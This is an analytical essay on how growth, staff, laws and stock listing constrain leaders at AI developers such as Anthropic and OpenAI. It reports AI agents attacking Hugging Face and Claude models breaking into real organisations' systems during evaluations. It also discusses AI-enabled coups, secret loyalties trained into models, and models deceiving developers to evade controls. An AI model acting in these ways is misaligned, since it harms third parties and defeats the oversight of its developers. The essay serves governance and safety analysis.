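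Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), chose to stay. He replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported that he considered the risk from present models low. A senior employee could thus say something alarming about the company's main product weeks before it sold shares to the public, though Anthropic had itself disclosed existential risk in its prospectus.

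Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. He also promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The resignation may have pushed him to act, but he had already signed the July statement, so he may have planned to anyway. Staff can embarrass a chief executive or make a problem harder to ignore, but they have no formal power to hold him accountable.

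### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic reported in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures measure the volume of code, and a large amount of routine code may matter less than one decision about what to build. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

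A separate Anthropic estimate, from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, comes closer to measuring who makes decisions. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The rise is so steep that moderate errors in the ratings behind the estimate would not change its direction. But those ratings came from Claude models, which had to judge whether Claude was leading a project or carrying out someone's instructions, and the two are hard to tell apart.

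Revenue per employee has also climbed. Anthropic took in about $17 billion from July to September with roughly 5,300 staff. That is around $3.2 million per employee, about 15 times the figure at the end of 2024. Higher sales explain much of the increase, so it is weak evidence of how many people the company could do without. Anthropic has also kept hiring. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff have joined since then.

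AI can make employees a weaker check even as their number grows. Engineers who each produce 45 times as much code cannot read it as closely as they once read their colleagues' work. They may approve a change because another AI system has checked it, and miss the detail that would have made them object.

### Fewer people, fewer refusals

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes what could happen if this continues. Even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI systems that surpass human experts in areas such as strategy and hacking could do the work instead, so a leader who controlled them would no longer have to persuade many people to help. According to the paper, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup this way. The same reasoning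 applies to lesser abuses within a company, such as hiding a bad test result.

A leader who needs fewer people for a project generally faces fewer possible refusals. Suppose a project needs *n* people, and each has an independent chance *p* of refusing or telling someone outside. The chance that nobody does either is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, that chance is about 8% for a project that needs 50 people and about 77% for one that needs five. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ.

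This could happen without anyone being fired if a company kept its researchers but gave them less of the important work because AI does it faster. Rose Hadshar, one of the report's authors, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that staff could also lose their jobs to AI systems loyal to a few people at the top. At present, she said, the need for cooperation "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". She said she would not be very worried about extreme concentrations of power if AI stopped improving at that point. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of leading research rose from almost nothing to a quarter within the following nine months.

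Boards might also gain power over chief executives as AI does more of the work. OpenAI's directors had to take Altman back partly because the company could not operate without its staff. A board that could keep the models running after a mass resignation would find it easier to dismiss a chief executive. But the directors would have to control the AI systems, and the chief executive and a few engineers might be the only people who knew how to run them.

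### Models that refuse and logs that remember

Developers could train models to refuse improper requests, as employees can. In its constitution, a published account of how Claude should behave, Anthropic instructs Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A model might refuse more reliably than an employee, since it owns no shares and has no career to protect.

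However, the leaders whom the model is supposed to refuse also decide how it is trained. If a model objects, they can retrain it, whereas a researcher who resigns can still talk to a journalist. A thousand copies of one model are also a much weaker safeguard than a thousand employees. The copies are likely to respond to the same order in much the same way, so in the calculation above they would count as closer to one person than to a thousand.

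Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone with access to training could build secret loyalties into a model. They recommend that developers audit models for such loyalties, set enforceable rules against misuse and share access to their best systems with several outside parties. Hadshar acknowledged to Qureshi that a company might want a hidden way to disable its models if a government used them to seize power, and that an audit that exposed it would remove that protection.

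AI labour could also make a company easier to oversee, because agents can leave a written record of what they did and people often don't. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. Few companies could reconstruct their employees' actions in that much detail. But the records did not help until a competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search them.

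## Legal duties that begin at a certain size or with a stock listing

OpenAI and Anthropic set up their first employee complaint channels voluntarily, and either company could have closed them. Since January 2026, California has required every large AI developer to have an anonymous channel and to show its directors what comes through it. Other duties begin when a company sells shares to the public. Higher revenue and a stock listing can each bring internal checks that leaders cannot remove on their own, although the two sets of duties protect different people.

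### Why size attracts rules

In 1978 the accounting scholars Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman proposed what others now call the political cost hypothesis. They argued that politicians can win support by taxing or regulating well-known companies, and that large profits make a company easier to target because few voters have reason to check whether the profits are excessive. They therefore expected large companies to try to look less profitable. They tested this on letters that companies had sent to the American accounting standards board about a plan to adjust accounts for inflation. Large companies were more likely to support the plan if it would lower their reported profits.

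Only half of this theory applies to AI developers. They have attracted special laws, but they advertise their growth because they need investors. According to The Legal 500, Anthropic claimed "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" in its first draft prospectus.

Another reason to exempt small companies is that paperwork costs them more in proportion to their revenue. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, though it conceded that their models might pose catastrophic risks later.

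### California's $500 million line

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its first threshold for developers at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used to train a model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws. A developer above that threshold counts as large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

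The revenue of affiliates, meaning any company under common control, also counts. A laboratory inside a high-revenue group is therefore large from the start, as xAI would be on SpaceX's revenue alone. An independent developer has more time before it counts as large. Anthropic took in $386 million in 2024 and $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, but would not have counted as large until January 2026.

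A large developer has four main duties that affect how it runs itself:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover how the company reviews test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices make sure this happens.
- It must review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with its reasons.
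- It must give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers or breaches of the law. The person who reported gets monthly updates, and directors and officers see the reports and the company's responses every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

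These duties give directors more information but no new power. A company could comply with a framework that leaves every final decision to the chief executive, and it could loosen that framework as long as it explained why. But breaking a rule that is still in the framework is now unlawful, which was not true when frameworks were voluntary.

The whistleblower protection also applies at smaller frontier developers. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to investigate the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, which the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter wanted protected. If an employee shows that a covered disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them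 anyway. Employees outside safety work have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would probably qualify only under the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

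Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the framework and reporting rules. The maximum penalty equals about 17 hours of sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026. Smaller frontier developers have some reporting duties, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

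An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had set a start date of 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, an exception most useful to developers big enough to win such contracts.

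### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical, although New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail".

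The amended text published by the New York State Senate is stricter than California's on reporting and enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and can write further reporting rules. A compulsory levy on large developers will fund the office, so none of them can threaten to withdraw its funding.

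The RAISE Act does less for people inside the company. It has no whistleblower provision of its own, requires no channel to the board, and rules out private lawsuits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent third-party audit, with a published summary, among the duties of large developers, but New York dropped that requirement when it amended the act.

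One New York duty becomes lighter after a stock listing. Every two years, a large developer must tell the office who owns it. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5%, but a public company must name only those who own at least 50%, and often no one does. Federal securities law partly makes up for this by requiring large holders of listed shares to identify themselves.

### Europe's Code of Practice

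The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This presumption applies regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers can show that they meet their duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice.

The code's eighth commitment concerns who is responsible for what within the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a signatory must define, assign and document responsibility for checking how well it manages systemic risk, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. This comes closer than either state law to making executives answer to a forum, because someone has to check the work and the directors have to hear the result. But the company chooses the checker,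 who may be an employee.

The European Commission enforces the act and can fine a developer that breaks it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum is $900 million. A developer may decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then comply with the act in some other way.

All three regimes measure a model partly by the computing used to train it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Position* that this is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, because users can add tools or let it compute for longer on each answer. They suggest that governments also regulate the organisations that provide the models, which would include Google DeepMind. California and New York already do this to some extent, but neither state's law applies to a developer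 that stays below the computing threshold, however much it earns.

### When a company must open its books

A private company in the United States must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish its accounts if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders on its books or 500 who are not "accredited" investors, meaning people whom the rules treat as rich or expert enough to look after themselves. Moini notes in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that the limit was 500 shareholders of any kind until 2012. Congress raised it that year and largely stopped counting employees who received shares as pay.

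A company with 200 institutional investors can therefore be worth $500 billion without having to publish the reports required of listed companies. Moini proposes new thresholds based on revenue, valuation or number of employees, which would require large AI developers to publish these reports even if they are not listed. This would give outsiders better information about the developers' finances and contracts, but Moini does not present it as a way to make models safer.

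Before a company can sell shares in a stock listing, SEC staff review its prospectus and can ask for changes. Anthropic first submitted its draft confidentially in June 2026. Over seven versions, it removed a claim about the fastest adoption in history and added a warning that its annualized revenue included sales to customers whom it later cut off for breaking its usage policy. The lawyer who compared the versions in The Legal 500 attributes these edits to the SEC, but had not seen its letters. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that some changes in such filings come from management or from new events.

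The timetable also forced Anthropic to disclose its contractual obligations. It had left the table of these obligations blank in every version up to the public filing of 26 October. Its June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November, so it filled in the table in an amendment on 2 November. Anthropic also disclosed another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments that were not in the table.

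### What a listing adds inside the company

A listed company must publish audited accounts every year, and its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify them. It also needs an audit committee composed entirely of independent directors. The committee hires and supervises the outside auditor, and must give employees a confidential way to complain about accounting.

Management then has to assess the company's internal controls, the checks that keep its financial records accurate. At large companies, the outside auditor must also give its own opinion on those controls. A newly listed company can wait until its second annual report, which in Anthropic's case will cover 2027. Companies with less than $1.235 billion in revenue can usually omit the auditor's opinion for up to five years after listing.

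Investors can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement. The company is liable to people who bought the shares even if it made an honest mistake, while directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives directors a personal reason to question executives before signing.

An audit committee does well on the four tests for a forum. Its members are independent, the auditor works for them rather than for the chief executive, and the company can be unable to raise money if the auditor refuses to approve the accounts. No AI developer is required to have a safety committee with comparable rights.

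### The exemption for controlled companies

Stock exchanges normally require independent directors to hold most board seats and to run the committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay. Nasdaq waives these rules for controlled companies such as Meta, in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. The reasoning is that a controlling shareholder can already discipline managers. The rules on audit committees still apply.

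Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is a controlled company. KSL attributes that status to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect most of the board, while The Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. The difference could matter once the founders' share ends, because Anthropic would remain a controlled company if its status rests on the trust.

If KSL is right, the trust has an odd effect. It was meant to check executives, but its power now exempts the company from other rules with the same purpose. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, to sit on the nominating committee. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. The trust can still choose its own directors whatever the committee recommends, so the exemption mainly weakens checks on how the other seats are filled.

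### Duties to investors and duties to the public

Securities law protects people who buy shares. It requires a company to disclose a danger if a reasonable investor would consider it important, but not to reduce that danger. Anthropic met this duty by warning that its technology could kill people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that the company mentioned the risk to humanity only briefly and played it down. A longer warning would have given investors more information, but it would not have made any model safer.

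California's and New York's AI safety laws do not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property, so a scandal that cut a developer's market value by $1 billion would not by itself be a catastrophe under either law.

The same false statement can break both securities law and California's AI safety law, with very different consequences. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of shares after falsely claiming in its prospectus that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities, and the shares fall 5% when the truth comes out. Investors could claim up to $2.5 billion, while California could seek $1 million. Executives would have a strong reason to be honest about safety, mainly because investors could sue. But that reason would cover only facts that affect the share price, and a risk that falls entirely on outsiders might not affect it.

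### Who can enforce a public benefit duty

Public benefit corporations are supposed to bridge this gap, but in Delaware only stockholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and at a private company they must own at least 2% of the shares to do so. At Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion.

A listing makes this barrier much lower. To sue, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation need 2% of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and they can combine their holdings. Many Anthropic employees have at least $1 million in vested stock, by Sacra's estimate, so two or three of them could qualify together once they had turned their options into shares. At SpaceX, by contrast, shareholders needed about $53 billion of stock to sue directors on the company's behalf.

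Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder than qualifying to bring it. Directors satisfy the duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Owning shares in the company is not normally a conflict by itself. A board that read a safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably have met the duty.

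Even a successful plaintiff would be unlikely to get damages from directors, because Delaware law does not treat a failure to balance these interests as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's charter says otherwise. A court order to stop or reconsider a decision is a more realistic remedy. It could be valuable before a model's release, but only if a stockholder learned of the decision in time. The law requires the company to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders.

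Conversely, an investor who thought Anthropic had delayed a profitable model for too long could sue, arguing that its directors had given too little weight to returns. Public benefit law has no equivalent of the state attorneys general who obtained terms from OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

### Internal auditors for safety

Gomez and colleagues propose giving AI developers an internal audit function that covers catastrophic risk as well as finances. Its head, the chief audit executive, would report directly to the board and submit a yearly plan for approval. The auditors would work separately from the teams that build models and the teams that work on their safety.

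Their work would cover three levels:

- **The model.** Do tests for dangerous abilities measure what they claim to, and do the filters hold up against determined users?
- **The systems around it.** Could the company detect a theft of the model or an agent that escaped its limits, and would anyone respond?
- **Governance.** Did the right people approve a release, with the right evidence, and did anyone override them?

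Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017 when hackers exploited a known flaw it had failed to patch. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. They suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

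Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Staff auditors can see secret material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may accuse them of lacking independence. Outside firms look more independent but know less about the company, and giving them full access creates a security risk. This can lead to a compromise, as when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

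In 2023, and probably again in 2026, OpenAI's directors depended on executives to tell them what was going wrong. An internal auditor would have helped with this. But auditors cannot stop a release. Their value depends on the board's willingness to act on what they find, and at a company like SpaceX the board answers to the chief executive. Neither state law requires internal audit. The New York Stock Exchange requires it of listed companies, but the requirement does not cover safety. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not require it.

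### Three developers compared

Suppose three independent developers have each trained a model above the American computing threshold. All three are Delaware public benefit corporations that operate in California, New York and the European Union, and they have too few shareholders to have to register with the SEC while private. The revenue in the table is for the previous calendar year. New York's duties apply from January 2027.

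| Duty | $100 million | $1 billion | $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic report on each new model; incident reports; no retaliation against safety staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the board on how well the company manages systemic risk | If it signs the EU code | If it signs the EU code | If it signs the EU code |
| Published safety framework that the company must follow | No | Yes | Yes |
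| Anonymous safety channel, with quarterly reports to directors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of major owners to New York | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published audited accounts; independent audit committee; liability for the prospectus | After listing | After listing | After listing |
| Outside auditor's opinion on financial controls | Up to five years after listing | Up to five years after listing, sooner if revenue passes $1.235 billion | From the second annual report after listing |
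| Stake needed to sue over public benefit | 2%; after listing, $2 million if that is less | 2%; after listing, $2 million if that is less | 2%; after listing, $2 million if that is less |

A developer takes on most of its legal duties to the public as its revenue grows from $100 million to $1 billion. Growing another thirtyfold, to $30 billion, adds no new duties, although the fine it could face in Europe rises with revenue. The American safety laws treat a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue the same as one the size of Anthropic.

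Once a developer is listed, independent directors must check its accounts, even if its revenue is only $100 million, but at that size it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. A private developer with $30 billion in revenue must publish one but can keep its accounts private. Anthropic was in this position for most of 2026, until it listed in November, and OpenAI still is.

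## Whether a larger developer has more to lose by breaking its word

California's fines are trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but losing its customers' trust could cost it billions, and that potential loss grows with its sales. A promise is a credible commitment if the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, so growth might make a developer's promises more credible even if nobody inside the company can enforce them. But the reward for breaking a promise can grow too, and customers care about some promises much more than others.

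### A simple model of reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would keep a promise that no court could enforce. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers cannot judge a product until they have bought it. A company can then cheat by charging a high price for a poor product, but customers who find out will not pay that price again. It keeps its promise only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the gain from cheating.

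In simplified form, a company keeps a costly promise if

p × R / r > G

Here p is the chance that customers discover and punish a breach, and R is the yearly profit that depends on their trust. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the company values money it has to wait a year for, so R / r is today's value of receiving R every year forever. G is the one-off gain from the breach. Klein and Leffler assumed that all customers hear of a breach, which makes p equal to 1.

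The figures in this table are invented:

| Case | p | R | r | Expected loss from a breach | G | Does it pay to keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 50% | $1 billion | 10% | $5 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Only R grows tenfold | 50% | $10 billion | 10% | $50 billion | $3 billion | Yes, by a much wider margin |
| R and G both grow tenfold | 50% | $10 billion | 10% | $50 billion | $30 billion | Yes, but the ratio is the same as for the small developer |
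| Large developer in a race | 50% | $10 billion | 50% | $10 billion | $60 billion | No |

Growth gives a developer more reason to keep its word if it raises only the profit that depends on trust (R). But the gain from breaking its word (G) often rises with sales too. Suppose a developer has promised a month of tests and is tempted to skip them. Its gain from releasing the model a month early depends on its monthly sales. Anthropic's averaged about $32 million a month in 2024 and $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If R and G grow at the same rate, a large developer has no better reason to keep its word than a small one.

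Size can still help by raising p, the chance that a broken promise is discovered. Klein and Leffler note that customers of a large company are more likely to know one another and compare experiences. Journalists and securities lawyers also watch a large developer more closely.

Expected growth is different from past growth. If the small developer's R were going to rise by 5% a year forever, it would have more future profit to protect, and its expected loss from a breach would double to $10 billion. Anthropic expects its own growth rate to fall over time, so this incentive to keep its word should weaken as the company matures.

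R is also smaller than it may look, because it includes only profit above what the company could earn by using its staff and equipment for something else. Klein and Leffler showed that if competition pushes prices down to cost, an honest company earns no such profit and so has nothing to lose by cheating. A price war between AI developers could therefore make their promises less credible, even while their revenue rose.

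### Why a race favours breaking promises

Suppose a developer's leaders believe there is a 40% chance each year that one company will permanently win the AI race, after which customers' trust will no longer matter. Adding this to the ordinary discount rate of 10%, they would value future profits as if r were 50%. They might also think a few months' lead could decide the winner, which would raise G. In the table, these two beliefs are enough to make a large developer break a promise it would otherwise have kept.

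Trust breaks down if everyone knows when the company will make its last sale. The company would have no reason to be honest in that sale, so customers would refuse to pay extra. With no extra income to lose later, it would have no reason to be honest in the sale before that either, and so on back to the first. Klein and Leffler found that promises can survive if the end date is uncertain, as it is for AI developers. But leaders who are confident that the race will end soon may behave as if they knew the date.

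thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI, and that it is unwilling to slow down alone. That is close to the belief that would tempt a developer to break its word. David Hsu, who teaches technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. But Anthropic does not always put speed first. It disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

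The model leaves out any desire to be honest for its own sake. Founders who care about their mission may keep promises even when breaking them would make more money. But they may also think the world will be safer if their company wins, which would make winning worth more to them than any profit.

### What business customers reward

Anthropic argues that customers pay for safety. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that those qualities are also needed to avoid disaster (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). If Amodei is right, much of the company's future profit depends on trust.

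Businesses that pay according to use supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and many can cut back or stop with little or no notice. Klein and Leffler expected less cheating when customers buy often, because frequent buyers can punish it sooner.

A contractual right to leave matters less to a customer who cannot do without the product. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives in 2026 and found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Anthropic has also been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel. These contracts protect Anthropic if demand falls, but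 they also delay any punishment from those customers if it breaks a promise.

Large customers can hold a supplier to its word more easily than small ones, because they have more resources to examine it and their threats to leave carry more weight. In 2025, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue. From January to September 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the top five together accounted for about 25%, or roughly $8 billion. Meanwhile, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Growth has made Anthropic less dependent on any one customer, so it can more easily refuse one that wants looser or stricter rules.

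Anthropic remains about as dependent on its cloud partners as before. Sales through them made up 48% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 47% in 2025. By favouring their own models, Amazon and Google could harm Anthropic more than any ordinary customer could, a risk Anthropic lists in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit. But they might do that for commercial reasons, whether or not Anthropic kept its promises.

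Anthropic also told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and its results. This is weak evidence that customers would leave, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes a more revealing warning, that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem in markets where buyers cannot tell which company made a bad product. Each company then bears only part of the loss from its own cheating, and the rest falls on honest companies.

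The summer of 2026 was a rough test of how customers respond to safety failures. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found break-ins by its own models, in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Financial Express. Revenue still rose that quarter, by nearly half at OpenAI and by 47% at Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue had grown about 145% in the previous quarter, but thezvi links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' in practical use.

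These were accidents rather than broken promises. Some customers may have left either company because of them, but any lost business was small compared with the growth in demand. Customers seem to react faster to a weaker model than to news of a safety failure.

### Computing commitments

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, according to Financial Express. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, had put the total at up to $807 billion, based on the first public version of the prospectus. The cost of some contracts depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, while its sales in the third quarter were running at about $68 billion a year.

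Customers have promised Anthropic much less. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

Klein and Leffler's theory implies that this imbalance should make Anthropic more trustworthy. If a company cheats and its customers leave, it must still pay its suppliers under any long contracts it cannot easily escape. Those contracts work like collateral, because they give the company more to lose by cheating.

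A larger developer has more to lose by breaking its word only if customers would leave because of the breach. If Anthropic would lose sales by keeping a promise, for example because extra tests delay a model, its customer contracts are a reason to break it. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available, which should be in December 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. During a three-month delay after that, it would owe SpaceX alone about $9.3 billion. It could still use the capacity to run its existing models, but it might have to cut prices if a competitor had released something better.

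Some of these commitments are more flexible. For example, Anthropic can cancel one SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. But it must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion however little computing it uses. Its cash reserves could cover a short delay, but not several years of weak sales.

The pressure would be greatest if growth slowed sharply. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned that such a slowdown could strain its finances and increase the risk of default under its financing agreements. A company close to default has little future profit to protect, so it may take risks it would once have refused.

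### The Pentagon dispute

The clearest case of a customer punishing Anthropic involves a limit that the company kept. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and asked that September to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that Anthropic also bars battlefield management and weapons development.

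Talks collapsed in February 2026, and President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. It was the first time the government had publicly given this label to an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

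The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully:

- In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation. She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and wanted to make a public example of the company.
- In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

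MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the September majority was concerned that Anthropic could enforce its limits by training them into Claude, so that a defence system might fail to act when the military needed it. A limit built into a model is more credible than one that exists only in a contract, but here that credibility became a reason to punish the company. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

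In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, the day after Anthropic's stock listing, when Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

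Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars, but no court has assessed that figure. Government contracts brought in less than 2% of revenue, so most of a loss that large would have to come from other customers. Anthropic warned that some might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Even so, its total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

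Growth probably made the limits easier to keep, because Anthropic had many other customers. A small company that relied on defence contracts might have had to give in. But the reputation model doesn't fully cover this dispute. It assumes that customers want the company to keep its promises, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits that mainly protected other people. The Pentagon could also influence Anthropic's other customers, which an ordinary buyer usually cannot do. The revenue figures are too broad to show whether other customers trusted Anthropic more for refusing.

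### Promises that protect other people

Customers notice when a model leaks their data or ruins their code, because they suffer the damage. They are much less likely to learn that a developer skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Any resulting harm would also fall mostly on people who never bought the product, while customers might get the model sooner or more cheaply.

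In the invented example, suppose customers have a 50% chance of discovering and punishing a breach that harms them, but only a 10% chance if it harms strangers. For the large developer that is not in a race, the expected loss is $50 billion if the breach harms customers and $10 billion if it harms strangers. Since the gain is $30 billion, the developer would keep its promise to customers and break its promise to strangers.

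Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the company's prospectus counts harm to others only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He has helped compile a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. One example is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. An organisation might be satisfied with such a system for years, and the people the system accuses are not customers who could cancel a contract.

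The interests of customers and outsiders sometimes coincide. A model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a bank and less likely to break into someone else's computers, which is the overlap Amodei has in mind. Customers also have a reason to care about outsiders who can sue them. The overlap is weakest when protecting outsiders means refusing a paying customer or delaying a model that customers want.

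Even if customers discover every breach, a company also cannot lose more than it is worth, while the harm a catastrophe does to others has no such limit. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A larger developer can lose more before it reaches its limit, but its shareholders lose nothing further from any harm beyond that.

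## Whether safety rules became stricter as revenue rose

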